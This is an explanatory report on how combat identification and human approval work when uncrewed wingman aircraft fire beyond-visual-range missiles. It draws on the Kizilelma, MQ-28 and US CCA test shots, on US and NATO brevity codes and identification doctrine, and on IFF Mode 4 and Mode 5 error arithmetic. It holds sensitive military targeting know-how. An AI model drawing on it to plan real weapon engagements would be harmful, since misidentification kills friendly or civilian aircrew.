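# Combat identification and the pilot's approval of an uncrewed wingman's missile shot

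## What does a pilot approve when an uncrewed wingman fires a missile?

An uncrewed wingman is a jet-powered, partly autonomous aircraft that flies with crewed aircraft and can carry weapons. The US Air Force calls it a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). In June 2026 it ordered two designs into production, Anduril's YFQ-44A and General Atomics' YFQ-42A. Boeing's Australian division builds the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, and the Turkish company Baykar builds the Kizilelma. Air forces want uncrewed wingmen because they can afford many of them. The two American designs cost about a third as much as an F-35A fighter, according to a US Air Force colonel quoted in Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone*. Rogoway (2026) reported in *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* that the service wants at least 500 of them by 2032. Pat Conroy, Australia's defence industry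 minister, spoke of at least three uncrewed aircraft for every crewed one in the Australian Department of Defence's *Press Conference, Sydney* (2025).

Trevithick (2026) wrote in *YFQ-44A Fury 'Fighter Drone' Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* that the main mission of the first American CCAs will be air-to-air combat. The missiles they carry can hit aircraft beyond visual range, too far away for the shooter to recognize by eye. According to Yaylali's *Kizilelma UCAV demonstrates BVR combat capability with Gökdogan missile*, the Turkish Gökdoğan missile has a range of more than 65 kilometres. At that distance a fighter ten metres across spans about half an arcminute, roughly half the size of the smallest detail normal eyesight can resolve, and an airliner would look like a shapeless speck.

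So the person who approves a shot at that range works from a display of tracks. A track is a computer's running estimate of one object's position and motion, with an identity label such as unknown, friend, suspect or hostile. Combat identification means characterizing a detected object accurately enough to support a decision to engage it. An error can lead to the loss of a civil aircraft or to fratricide, which is a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces.

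### One engagement, step by step

Suppose a crewed fighter and an uncrewed wingman are on patrol together, and another aircraft comes into radar range 65 kilometres ahead.

The radar handles detection. It transmits a pulse and picks up an echo about 0.43 milliseconds later. The delay gives the distance, the direction of the beam gives the bearing, and the shift in the echo's frequency gives the speed of approach. A single echo might be noise, rain or a flock of birds, so the computer predicts where a real aircraft would be at the next look and checks for an echo there. After several matches, it opens a track.

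Other sensors may add to the same track. An infrared sensor on the fighter might pick up heat from the same direction, while a radar on a third aircraft measures the range from another angle. Sensor fusion combines these reports into one track with one identity. Aircraft share the reports over a data link, a radio network that passes tracks between computers. US and allied forces mostly use Link 16, which is encrypted. Pilots were firing on tracks from other sensors before there were uncrewed wingmen. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported on a test over Utah in which an F-15E pilot shot down a cruise missile target with an AIM-120, the standard American medium-range air-to-air missile. The pilot used targeting data sent over Link 16 from JLENS, an Army radar system that hung from a pair of tethered balloons.

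At this point the computers have an object's range, bearing and speed, but these do not show whose aircraft it is. The best-known source of identification evidence is IFF (identification friend or foe), a coded radio signal to which a friendly aircraft's transponder replies. A valid reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, since airliners do not answer military codes and transponders break. Crews and computers also use the shape of the radar return, radio emissions, flight path and reports from other units. How much of this evidence a military must have before it may label a track hostile depends on its rules of engagement, the orders that state when and against what its crews may use force.

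The shot is then authorized by someone with engagement authority, which is the power to order or permit fire at a particular target. This may be the pilot, a controller in another aircraft or a commander on the ground. They have little time to decide, because two jets approaching each other at 300 metres per second each will close 65 kilometres in under two minutes, and detection, tracking and identification have already used up some of that.

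Once it has permission, the wingman flies to a position from which the missile can reach the target. Its computer gives the missile the target's position and velocity, then launches it. The missile first uses its own navigation to steer towards the point where the target should be, and an aircraft may send it corrections. Near the target, it switches on a small radar in its nose, called the seeker, which searches for an echo in the expected place. The missile then steers towards the echo's source. The Gökdoğan has this kind of seeker, with mid-course corrections as an option, and the AIM-120 works similarly.

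The seeker measures the same sort of quantities as the radar that made the first detection. Its filters against jamming and decoys help it stay on an aircraft, but they do not establish whose aircraft it is. On 19 November 2025, Baykar's Kizilelma locked its radar onto an F-16 and scored a hit with a simulated Gökdoğan, as the company announced in *HISTORIC TRIAL FOR BAYRAKTAR KIZILELMA* (2025). The F-16 was a Turkish Air Force jet playing the target, and the lock worked because it returned a radar echo, even though it was friendly. Any protection for friendly and civil aircraft therefore has to come before launch, from the identification and from the person who authorizes the shot.

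### The Kizilelma shot, November 2025

Air forces and manufacturers have publicly announced four radar-guided missile shots from uncrewed wingmen. Baykar announced the earliest on 30 November 2025. Yaylali dates the shot to 29 November, and The Aviationist (2025) dates it to the 28th. According to Baykar's *A NEW CHAPTER IN AVIATION HISTORY!* (2025), the Kizilelma used its own MURAD radar to detect and track a jet-powered target drone off Sinop, on Turkey's Black Sea coast, then destroyed it with a Gökdoğan missile. Five Turkish F-16s flew with the Kizilelma, and the commander of the air force watched from one of them.

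Baykar did not say who authorized the shot. Turkish Minute's *Turkey's Kizilelma combat drone completes first radar-guided missile strike* (2025) reports the company's claim that an unmanned aircraft had for the first time independently used such a missile on a target outside the operator's line of sight. "Independently" could mean that the Kizilelma needed no other aircraft's radar, which fits the rest of the account, or that it needed no permission to fire. The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, considered the second reading very unlikely for a first test, and in *Not today, but soon* (2026) guessed that a crew member in one of the F-16s gave the word. The guess is reasonable, but the article offers no source for it. The Aviationist wrote that the aircraft's exact autonomous capabilities are not known.

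Aselsan, which makes the radar, said the Kizilelma also had an IFF system and a secure data link, and that both were active during the engagement. As far as Yaylali reported, Aselsan did not say whether the IFF system interrogated the target or whether the answer affected the shot. The accounts of the other three shots do not mention IFF.

### The MQ-28 shot, December 2025

The Australian test is the best documented of the four. On 8 December 2025, over the Woomera range in South Australia, an MQ-28 destroyed a jet-powered Phoenix target drone with an AIM-120. The test also involved the F/A-18F Super Hornet, a two-seat fighter, and the E-7A Wedgetail, a converted airliner with a large radar on its back and a cabin of operators who direct other aircraft.

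According to Boeing (2025), the aircraft took off from separate locations, and once they were airborne an operator in the Wedgetail took "custodianship" of the MQ-28, overseeing safety and the engagement. The Super Hornet flew in formation with the MQ-28 and provided sensor coverage. Once the Super Hornet had identified and tracked the target, the three aircraft shared the targeting data. The MQ-28 adjusted its position, received authorization from the Wedgetail and fired. Air Marshal Stephen Chappell, the chief of the Australian air force, likewise told the press that the target was handed off to the Wedgetail, whose custodian then "provided the command authorities" for the MQ-28 to engage. Air Data News reported that a Wedgetail operator held engagement authority throughout.

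In the MQ-28 test at Woomera, the crew whose sensors found the target and the person who approved the shot sat in different aircraft. This differs from the usual picture of a fighter pilot approving a wingman's shot from the cockpit. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Australian MQ-28 CCA Downs Drone in Milestone Air-to-Air Test*, the general concept is that fighters or bombers control the collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) that fly with them. Earlier in 2025, a Wedgetail operator had controlled two MQ-28s at once, so the person approving a shot may also have more than one wingman to watch.

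Kym Bergmann, editor of the *Asia Pacific Defence Reporter*, writes in *MQ-28A Ghost Bat comes of age* that the track went from a Super Hornet to the Wedgetail and then to the MQ-28, which "made the decision autonomously about when to fire". His account and Boeing's could both be true, despite the apparent contradiction, if the operator gave permission to engage the Phoenix and the software then chose the moment when the missile had the best chance of a hit. Boeing called the event an "autonomous weapon engagement", which is consistent with this reading.

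Neither Boeing nor the Australian military said whether the MQ-28 could identify and track the target without help, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* notes that photographs from the trial do not show the infrared search sensor that some MQ-28s carry in the nose. The Aviationist's *Boeing's MQ-28A Ghost Bat Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM at Target Drone* (2025) treats the aircraft as a launch platform that used data from the two crewed aircraft, which seems the best reading of the public information. Neither the company nor the government has published the complete control arrangement, the data links involved or which sensors supplied data just before launch, according to Defense-Aerospace's *MQ-28A Ghost Bat Completes First Live AIM-120 AMRAAM Air-to-Air Shot* (2025).

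### The two American shots, 2026

In July 2026 a YFQ-44A took off from Edwards Air Force Base in California and fired an AIM-120 over the Mojave Desert. The Air Force called the target a "digital target" and Anduril called it simulated, so it presumably existed only as data. Mark Shushnar, an Anduril vice president, said that the company's Lattice software "ingested a target track", that an operator tasked the aircraft to engage the target, and that the aircraft fired as instructed. He did not say where the track came from, who the operator was or where the operator sat. He called it a "beyond-line-of-sight" strike, which suggests that the operator was some distance from the action, but he did not specify whose line of sight he meant.

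Sources differ on whether the missile was live. Breaking Defense and Trevithick called it a live munition, but Stassis reported in Military Times that an Air Force spokesperson had described it as an inert AIM-120. Both descriptions may be correct, since some people would call a missile inert if it had a working rocket motor and guidance section but no explosive warhead. The Air Force has not clarified this. General Ken Wilsbach, its chief of staff, told Breaking Defense that the missile "was tracking the target" and declined to give more details, citing operational security. The target was digital and returned no radar echo, so whatever the missile tracked must have reached it as data. The shot therefore tested release and some part of the guidance, but probably could not have tested the seeker's final search in the usual way.

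The YFQ-42A followed in November 2026 on the Navy's China Lake range, also in California. It too fired at a digital target, and D'Urso (2026), in *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*, describes its AIM-120 as live. The launch was new because the missile came from an internal weapons bay, which helps keep the aircraft's radar signature small. Less has been reported about the human role than for the YFQ-44A. In a statement quoted by Rogoway, the Air Force said that earlier flights with inert missiles had checked the aircraft's handling, its data link with the weapon and whether it executed operator commands precisely. Airforce Technology's *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*, which summarizes the Air Force and General Atomics statements, gives the same information. Neither Rogoway nor Airforce Technology names the source of the track or the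 person who gave the order.

### Two statements about who decides

The U.S. Air Force's release announcing the July shot, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, describes the human's part in two ways, a paragraph apart. It states as policy that CCAs "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that the decision to release any weapon "remains exclusively with a human operator", who keeps command and control of the aircraft at all times. It also quotes General Dale White, who manages the Pentagon's critical major weapon systems, as saying the tests confirm that a CCA can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

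The two are compatible if "decision" and "sequence" refer to different things. A human would decide that the aircraft should attack a target, and the aircraft would handle the rest, including where to fly, when to release the missile and what data to load into it. Anduril's account of the July test and Boeing's account of Woomera both fit this reading. In Anduril's account, an operator tasked the aircraft against a track that was already in the system.

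How much the human decides then depends on the parameters, which neither White nor the release defines. A pilot could limit them to a single track. A pilot could also set them broadly, for example by allowing the CCA to engage anything its software labels hostile inside a box of airspace during the next ten minutes. A human would still have made a decision, but before the particular aircraft appeared, and the software's label would determine whether the decision covered that aircraft. The Air Force's promise that CCAs will not employ weapons autonomously suggests narrow parameters, but its wording does not quite exclude broad ones.

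Baykar has been more open about its plans. The Strategist reports that the company says Kizilelmas will eventually fly patrol and interception missions autonomously in designated airspace, and suggests this may mean zones where anything in the air is an allowable target. In such a zone, an aircraft's location would identify it as a target, so a human who approves the zone approves in advance every aircraft that enters it as a target.

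### What the tests did not have to find out

In all four shots, the people involved knew what the target was before takeoff. Two of the targets were drones launched by range staff, and the other two were digital. Friendly aircraft were also flying at Woomera and off Sinop, and a missile could in principle have hit them, but the test plan listed every participant. The crews had only to match an echo to the target's entry, although Boeing said that the Super Hornet "identified" the Phoenix.

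A test of combat identification would need to leave the person with engagement authority in real doubt about which aircraft is which. The organizers might put several aircraft in the air, including a friendly one with a broken transponder and something that flies like an airliner, and then count the wrong approvals and the wrong refusals. In the statements and press reports on these shots, Baykar, Aselsan, Boeing, the Australian defence department, Anduril and the US Air Force describe no such test. They may have run one in secret or in simulators, and the public record is thin, as Wilsbach's reticence shows. It would also be odd to start with such a test, because a first missile shot from a new aircraft has to show that the missile comes off cleanly and goes where it should, and engineers have good reason to remove every other uncertainty.

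The Air Force says that before the shots it checked whether the data link worked and whether the aircraft executed operator commands precisely. Both are necessary, but they concern what happens after the human has decided. If the operator approves a shot at a mislabelled airliner, an aircraft that executes commands precisely will fire at it.

Airforce Technology reported that both American designs were due to join aircraft already in service for an exercise called Emerald Flag in December 2026. More aircraft in the same sky produce more tracks, including more friendly ones. The Wedgetail operator at Woomera approved a shot at a target that another crew had found, and knew from the test plan that it was a Phoenix. In a war, the operator or pilot would see a similar symbol on a similar screen but would have no test plan to identify the aircraft.

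## What must be established before firing at an aircraft nobody can see?

Before firing at a distant aircraft outside a test range, a crew must establish whose it is and whether they have permission to shoot at it. American forces handle these separately. They use one radio word for an identified enemy and another for an enemy they may fire at, and the officer who classifies a track might not have the authority to order a shot.

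### BOGEY, BANDIT and HOSTILE

Military crews shorten their radio messages with brevity codes, which are words or short phrases with agreed meanings. The US services share a list published by the Air Land Sea Space Application Center (ALSSA), *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2025). In this list, a BOGEY is a contact whose identity is unknown. A BANDIT is an aircraft positively identified as an enemy under the theatre's criteria, but the word "does not imply direction or authority to engage". HOSTILE means that the contact is an enemy and that the rules of engagement authorize firing at it.

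Suppose controllers watch an enemy fighter take off from its own base and fly along its own side of a border. They know it is an enemy aircraft, so they call it a BANDIT. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017) explains that rules of engagement may forbid shots across an international boundary or beyond visual range. If the border rule is in force, the fighter becomes HOSTILE when it crosses, although nobody has learned anything new about whose it is. It would also become HOSTILE if a commander lifted the rule while it was still on its own side.

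"Hostile" is also a label that a data link can attach to a track to show its identity. On the radio, however, the brevity term HOSTILE means that fire is authorized, and ALSSA prints a warning beside the term against confusing the two. The Joint Chiefs let the commander of a joint force approve what each classification means in a given operation, and expect changes to the meaning of "hostile" to go out in the current special instructions to crews. NATO's list of brevity terms does not include HOSTILE, so an American pilot cannot assume that an allied controller uses it in the American sense.

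A pilot calls DECLARE to ask the controller what a contact is. The controller can answer FRIENDLY, NEUTRAL, BOGEY, BANDIT or HOSTILE. Other possible replies are UNABLE and CLEAN, which means there is no sensor information on the aircraft. The controller replies FURBALL when friendly and non-friendly aircraft are within five nautical miles (about nine kilometres) of each other. The controller must give a full position or a track number with the answer, because a correct identification is dangerous if the pilot applies it to the wrong contact. The pilot can also ask about a group, which in air combat means any number of contacts within three nautical miles of each other in range and azimuth.

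### Positive and procedural identification

The Joint Chiefs divide the methods of identification into positive and procedural ones. Positive identification rests on evidence about the particular aircraft. Their list includes:

- a reply to an IFF interrogation;
- a PPLI (precise participant location and identification) message, in which a Link 16 user reports its own position and identity;
- a radar contact that matches an authenticated voice report of position;
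- non-cooperative target recognition, which infers an aircraft's type from its radar return or emissions without any reply from it;
- recognition by eye.

They also count an aircraft's point of origin as a source of positive identification.

An IFF reply, a PPLI message or an authenticated voice report can show that an aircraft is friendly, but their absence does not show that it is an enemy. For positive evidence that it is an enemy, a crew mostly has to rely on the aircraft's origin, signature or appearance.

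Procedural identification instead depends on whether an aircraft follows airspace rules. A commander might tell returning aircraft to fly home through a particular corridor, below a set altitude and within a set half-hour. Controllers assume an aircraft following these instructions is friendly. They may assume one breaking them is hostile, provided nobody has positively identified it as something else. American crews call an unknown contact a RIDER if it follows the safe-passage rules and a GOPHER if it does not.

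Identifying aircraft by whether they keep to a set corridor, speed and altitude requires no special equipment on board, but it can produce errors. A friendly pilot with a damaged engine may be unable to hold the required speed or altitude, and an enemy who learns the corridor can fly down it. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Airspace Control* (2024) directs planners to limit the enemy's chances of exploiting identification procedures for uncrewed aircraft. These aircraft must also follow the prescribed procedures to avoid friendly fire.

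Controllers can also infer an aircraft's identity from the aircraft near it. If one track in a formation is an enemy, they may treat the others as enemies too. The Joint Chiefs call this formation assessment, or "guilt by association". A friendly fighter chasing an enemy could be misidentified this way because it is flying close to the enemy. The Joint Chiefs acknowledge that the practice raises the risk of both attacking friends and protecting enemies, and they recommend care in choosing how close aircraft must be for this to apply.

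The US Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) treats electronic methods of identification as the fastest and most reliable, and visual and procedural methods as less practical but sometimes necessary. It distinguishes three levels of combat identification: whether the object is friend, foe or neutral, what type of platform it is, and what it intends to do. Evidence at one level does not always settle another. A signature might show that a contact is a particular model of fighter, but the crew still has to infer that it belongs to the enemy, and an enemy fighter might be on its way to attack, to defect or to land.

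### Who may identify, commit and engage

The Joint Chiefs describe three authorities, all of which start with senior commanders. The joint force commander normally delegates identification authority, the power to assign an identity to an unknown contact, to the commander in charge of air operations and air defence. That officer can pass it to regional or sector commanders if the joint force commander allows it. People at the tactical level normally apply the identification policy, and the Joint Chiefs caution that whoever gets the job must be able to do it in real time.

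Commit authority is the power to make a weapon or aircraft prepare for an engagement, for example by sending a fighter to intercept a contact. Firing requires a separate engagement authority, which the force commander normally delegates to the area air defence commander, who may delegate it further. Even when one unit holds both authorities, intercepting and firing are separate decisions. A force commander may give tactical units commit authority but keep engagement authority at a higher level, so that a junior unit cannot escalate a conflict by accident.

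The person on the radio is often a controller. The US Air Force allows the area air defence commander to delegate engagement authority to a control and reporting centre, a ground station that tracks aircraft and directs fighters, and says this centre may be the lowest tactical level with that authority when the means of identification are limited. An AWACS is a radar aircraft with controllers aboard, like the Australian Wedgetail. It can identify threats and assign weapons to them, but can perform only some of the centre's functions. NATO added AWACS to its list of identification authorities in 2024.

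A pilot may therefore hold all three authorities, or may only carry out someone else's decision. Crews normally find the applicable rules of engagement in the special instructions attached to the air tasking order, the document that assigns missions. Self-defence is the standing exception. The Joint Chiefs say that unit commanders always have the right and obligation to defend their units, and other US forces nearby, against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent.

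The Joint Chiefs replaced their 2017 edition in April 2023, and the US Air Force then compared its own doctrine with the new text. Its *Summary of Key Changes for AFDP 3-01, Counterair Operations* lists only one change to combat identification, which is the replacement of "attaining" with "achieving" in the definition.

At Woomera, one crew identified the target and another held engagement authority. A pilot with an American uncrewed wingman could divide the work similarly, by giving the wingman standing permission to intercept anything that enters a certain area while keeping the decision to fire. General White's "pilot-defined parameters" could cover permission to intercept or permission to fire. A misidentification sends the wingman to the wrong place if the pilot has delegated only the intercept, but it can bring down an airliner if the pilot has also delegated the shot.

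Patriot missile batteries and ships with the Aegis combat system can also assign identities automatically, which the Joint Chiefs say reduces workload and saves time in a crowded sky. They also say a mistake could result in friendly fire, an attack on civilians, or protection for an enemy. A human may still hold engagement authority over a track that a computer has labelled, so the human's decision to fire can depend on an automatic identification.

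### A worked example of an identification matrix

Commanders turn their criteria into an identification matrix, which the Joint Chiefs describe as a logic tree. Its series of tests sorts a track into categories such as friendly, hostile, unknown or neutral, and follows it while it stays in the area. The actual criteria are classified. Even ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Air and Missile Defense* (2023), which covers combat identification more generally, requires a government login, and its appendices are on a classified network.

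The following matrix is therefore only an illustration, with invented criteria. It has four tests, and each points towards an enemy if the answer is yes:

1. Does the contact fail to give a valid friendly IFF reply? American crews report such a contact as SPADES.
2. Did radar first detect it over enemy territory? OUTLAW is the word for a contact that meets the origin criteria.
3. Does its radar signature match a type that the enemy flies? PRINT reports a valid signature reading.
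4. Is there no civil flight plan that matches it?

Suppose a fast contact is approaching from 65 kilometres away. It gives no reply, radar first picked it up over enemy territory, and no flight plan matches it, but the fighter's radar cannot get a usable signature. Three of the four criteria are met and the fourth is unresolved. The rule determines what the crew calls the contact and whether they may fire.

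| Invented rule | Radio word | May the crew fire? |
|---|---|---|
| An enemy must meet all four tests; crews may fire only at identified enemies | BOGEY | No |
| An enemy must meet tests 1 and 4, and either 2 or 3; crews may fire at any identified enemy | HOSTILE | Yes |
| Identity as in the row above, but a shot beyond visual range also requires a signature match | BANDIT | No |
| An enemy must meet all four tests, but the commander has declared "weapons free" | BOGEY | Yes |

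The last row uses a weapons control status, a general order about when units may fire. ALSSA defines three. Under "weapons tight", crews may fire only at targets positively identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at targets not identified as friendly, in accordance with the current rules of engagement. Under "weapons hold", they may fire only in self-defence or on a formal order. When a commander moves from tight to free, the lack of identification that ruled out a shot at the contact no longer does so, and crews may fire if the rules of engagement allow it, even though the evidence in the example has not changed.

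The same four answers would fit either an enemy fighter or a friendly strike aircraft on its way home. The friendly aircraft might have crossed into enemy territory too low for radar to detect, lost its transponder to enemy fire and appeared on radar as it climbed out. It would have no civil flight plan, and the rule in the second row would classify it as HOSTILE. A stricter origin test, requiring someone to have watched the contact take off from an enemy airfield, would protect this pilot, but it would also stop the rule from identifying any enemy fighter whose takeoff nobody saw.

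An airliner could produce the same answers if it had left the enemy's capital and the military had not received its flight plan. The Joint Chiefs note that civil aircraft may use international air corridors, even those an adversary operates, until the proper authority closes the route and issues a notice. A real matrix would probably include speed, altitude and other tests that could distinguish an airliner from a fighter. Adding tests helps only if they can distinguish between aircraft that the existing tests confuse. In the example, neither the missing reply nor the missing flight plan can distinguish an enemy fighter from a damaged friendly one, although they look like two pieces of evidence.

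### From visual identification to several kinds of evidence

American fighters in the Vietnam War carried the radar-guided AIM-7 Sparrow, which could hit aircraft beyond visual range. But for most of the war, the rules generally required a crew to identify its target by eye before firing, because many of the aircraft over North Vietnam were American. There were exceptions, and late in the war some F-4 Phantoms carried equipment that could detect North Vietnamese MiGs' transponder replies.

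The rule requiring visual identification took away much of the missile's advantage. If a crew can recognize an aircraft's type only once it appears ten arcminutes wide, a fighter ten metres across has to come within about 3.4 kilometres. Two jets closing at a combined 600 metres per second cover that distance in less than six seconds. In that time the crew has to identify the aircraft, obtain permission and fire, or else turn and fight at close quarters. Throughout the approach, the crew is also within reach of any long-range missile the enemy carries.

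In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition allowed shots beyond visual range but generally required more than one means of identification. A crew might combine the lack of a friendly transponder reply with a signature that indicated the aircraft's type, or get part of the evidence from an AWACS controller. Crews could therefore fire from farther away than a visual identification rule would have allowed, but a missing reply alone was generally not enough to justify a shot. NATO now gives similar advice. It calls visual identification "both difficult and risky" and makes electronic interrogation the primary means, but it warns against relying on interrogator data alone and calls for agreement from at least one other source.

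### What strict and loose rules cost

Each additional requirement makes a crew less likely to fire on a friendly or civil aircraft by mistake, but also less likely to be allowed to fire on an enemy. Suppose, with invented figures, that a crew can obtain each of two kinds of evidence on 70 per cent of enemy aircraft. If the two are independent, a crew that must have both can fire at only 49 per cent of them. Gathering more evidence also takes time. At a closing speed of 600 metres per second, an enemy gets 12 kilometres closer during 20 seconds spent on a second source.

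Suppose each of two kinds of evidence wrongly points to an enemy for one friendly aircraft in 50. If the errors are independent, both will be wrong for only one in 2,500. But the errors may have a common cause. A hit that destroys a transponder can also force the pilot off the safe-passage route, so a matrix that combines IFF with procedural identification may misidentify friendly aircraft as hostile at a rate closer to one in 50 than one in 2,500.

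The commander decides how to balance the risk of friendly fire against the risk of letting an enemy through. The Joint Chiefs describe a defence against many aircraft and cruise missiles at once, some perhaps with nuclear, biological or chemical warheads. They write that defenders may then have to accept less certain identification and more risk of friendly fire to reduce the chance that an attacker reaches its target. NATO also notes that constraints on air defences reduce friendly losses but can let enemy aircraft or missiles through without being fired at.

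The US Air Force is also concerned that strict rules requiring higher approval for everything may get crews into the habit of waiting for it even when they could act. Its doctrine quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth on Afghanistan, where senior officers far from the fighting intervened in tactical decisions and fast-moving targets sometimes got away. The comparison is loose, because those targets were on the ground and the delay came mainly from the number of people involved in approving an attack, but an air-to-air shot leaves even less time to consult someone else.

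In its sample table of airspace risks, NATO allows no such trade for civil aircraft. It lists the acceptable risk to civil aviation from any military system as "none" and the time to accept one as "never". The table covers keeping aircraft and weapons apart in shared airspace, so it does not set the standard of proof for a missile shot. If it were applied literally to a shot, it would rule out firing at any contact that might still be an airliner, and a commander facing a cruise missile attack could find that hard to obey.

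Uncrewed wingmen could make a strict identification rule less dangerous to follow. NATO lets commanders accept a higher risk of friendly fire for uncrewed aircraft than for crewed ones, using artillery and rocket fire as its example. A commander might likewise send an uncrewed wingman closer to an unknown contact than a pilot could safely go, to get a signature or a camera image. If the contact turned out to be an enemy and fired first, the air force would lose an aircraft but no crew. That advantage holds at least until the contact comes within range of the crewed fighter, the radar aircraft or the city behind them.

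## What can a transponder reply or a radar signature prove?

Two of the four tests in the invented matrix, the IFF interrogation and the radar signature, rely on electronics. IFF can confirm only friends, because an aircraft that doesn't reply could be an enemy, an airliner, a neutral military aircraft or a friend with the wrong code. A radar signature can indicate an enemy, but only by identifying the aircraft's type.

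### From interrogation to display

*Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* (1993), written for Congress by the US Office of Technology Assessment, describes how identification friend or foe (IFF) works. After a radar detects something, an interrogator transmits pulses at 1,030 megahertz through an antenna that points the same way as the radar. An aircraft in the beam with a working transponder replies at 1,090 megahertz in all directions. The interrogator matches the reply to a radar contact by its direction and time of arrival, allowing for a known delay inside the transponder.

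The older modes have no encryption. The interrogator sends a pair of pulses, and the gap between them determines what the transponder sends back. A gap of 8 microseconds requests the aircraft's identification code, and one of 21 microseconds requests its altitude. The identification reply has twelve time slots, each with or without a pulse, which allows 4,096 codes. Civil air traffic control uses the same frequencies and both modes, so an airliner can answer a fighter's civil query but not its military one. The code may help a controller find the airliner's flight plan, but it is weak proof of identity because the crew sets it.

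Mode 4 requires a secret key. Its query starts with four synchronization pulses, followed by up to 32 pulses of encrypted data. The transponder checks the data and ignores invalid queries, so that it does not reveal a friendly aircraft's position to everyone who sends a query. If the query is valid, the transponder replies with three pulses after one of 16 possible delays. The interrogator then checks the reply. If the reply is valid, a friendly mark appears beside the contact on the operator's display.

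That mark appears only if the friendly aircraft's transponder is working, switched on and loaded with the current key, the interrogator works, and nothing blocks the signal. If these five conditions fail independently, about one friendly aircraft in 20 will not get the mark even if each condition holds 99 per cent of the time, a figure invented for illustration.

The mark is much less likely to appear beside an enemy. Suppose 90 of every 100 contacts are friendly and 10 are hostile, 95 per cent of friends reply, and the system wrongly records a reply from one hostile aircraft in 1,000. On average, 85.5 friends and 0.01 enemies get the mark, so about one mark in 8,500 is wrong.

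Errors of this kind are more likely when aircraft fly close together. An interrogator beam three degrees wide is 3.4 kilometres across at a range of 65 kilometres. If a friendly fighter and the enemy it is chasing are both inside the beam at nearly the same range, the computer may attach the friend's reply to the enemy. An enemy could also try to imitate a friendly reply, which is one reason for encrypting the signals and changing the keys.

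### What Mode 5 added

The Pentagon first planned to replace this equipment, known as Mark XII, with a more secure system called Mark XV, but cancelled Mark XV in 1990 because of its complexity and cost. About 25,000 Mark XII sets were still in use in 1993, and the forces could not have afforded a Mark XV for every platform. A friendly aircraft without a set would look like any other silent contact, and the Office of Technology Assessment questioned the value of an IFF system too expensive for everyone to carry.

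Mode 5 is a later and less ambitious upgrade. *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a 2014 assessment by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), describes Mode 5's new encryption and waveform. Mode 5 also adds a random delay to each reply so that replies from aircraft flying close together do not overlap. The transmitted code changes every few seconds, according to the defence magazine Armada International.

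Mode 5 also adds a "lethal interrogation", a final query that a shooter sends just before releasing a weapon. A Mode 5 transponder answers it even in standby, so the query could save a friendly pilot who has silenced the transponder to avoid detection. With an uncrewed wingman, designers must choose which aircraft sends the query and whether a friendly reply blocks the launch automatically or only changes the operator's display. If it only changes the display, the operator would have a few seconds to notice.

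US and allied forces tested Mode 5 off the American East Coast in June 2013, flying 272 of 294 planned sorties. Sets from different manufacturers worked with one another on F-15s, F-16s and several other aircraft. However, a ship with the Aegis combat system could not start its interrogator at first because the published instructions were wrong. Both Aegis and the Patriot missile system needed improvement before they could make full use of lethal interrogation. Some command systems could not pass a Mode 5 identification directly over Link 16 because the services had not all adopted the same version of the message standard. A controller could therefore have seen a valid friendly reply that the link did not carry to the shooter.

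The services planned to declare full operational capability in fiscal year 2020. NATO has since required its members to convert, according to Army Recognition's *New Raytheon IFF transponders will help protect pilots from friendly fire* (2023). By 2025 Mode 5 was the alliance's standard, but equipment certification continued. That February, the Italian defence ministry's airworthiness directorate (DAAA) issued *AER(EP).P-18* (2025), which sets out its role as the national authority for certifying IFF sets and the aircraft that carry them. Stickney reports in *NATO Selects ASELSAN to Integrate Secure Friend-or-Foe Identification Into MANPADS* that NATO is also extending Mode 5 to soldiers with shoulder-fired missiles through an agreement with Aselsan.

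Military uncrewed aircraft must also have a certified Mode 5 transponder before they fly missions, according to the trade directory Unmanned Systems Technology. None of these sources gives the share of aircraft with a working set in 2026, and a requirement to fit Mode 5 does not show that every aircraft has it. Some countries outside NATO have chosen other systems. Brazil's air force, for example, has been developing its own Mode 4 system, according to Shephard Media's *Brazilian IFF programme makes cyber progress*. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that a coalition may have a "patchwork" of identification equipment and advise planning for it.

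### How many silent contacts are friendly?

Suppose again that a radar detects 100 aircraft, 90 friendly and 10 hostile, and that hostile aircraft never give a valid reply. If 5 per cent of the friends fail to reply, there will be 4.5 silent friends on average and 10 silent enemies. Friends then make up 4.5 out of 14.5 silent contacts, or 31 per cent. The general formula is

friendly share of silent contacts = (F × p) / (F × p + H),

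where F is the number of friendly aircraft, p is the fraction of them that fail to reply, and H is the number of hostile aircraft. The table uses the same invented population.

| Friends that fail to reply | Silent friends | Silent enemies | Friendly share of silent contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | 10 | 31% |
| 20% | 18 | 10 | 64% |
| 100%, because the interrogator has failed | 90 | 10 | 90% |

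If the interrogator has failed, a contact that doesn't reply is as likely to be friendly as it was before the query. A crew would probably suspect its own equipment if 100 aircraft failed to reply, but it has no such clue when it interrogates a single approaching contact. The cruiser USS Gettysburg had IFF faults when its crew shot down an American F/A-18 in 2024.

The mix of aircraft matters as much as the equipment. If there are 50 friends and 50 enemies in the sky, with the same 5 per cent failure rate, friends make up less than 5 per cent of the aircraft that do not reply. The Office of Technology Assessment expected that after the Cold War the United States would fight mostly with overwhelming air superiority. It argued that in such a war an unidentified aircraft picked at random would probably be friendly, so a missing reply would probably not justify firing.

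Civil aircraft weaken the evidence further. If 20 airliners join the original 100 aircraft and 5 per cent of friends fail to reply, there are 34.5 silent contacts, and only 29 per cent of them are hostile. The airliners may answer a civil query, but one with a failed transponder would answer neither the civil nor the military query.

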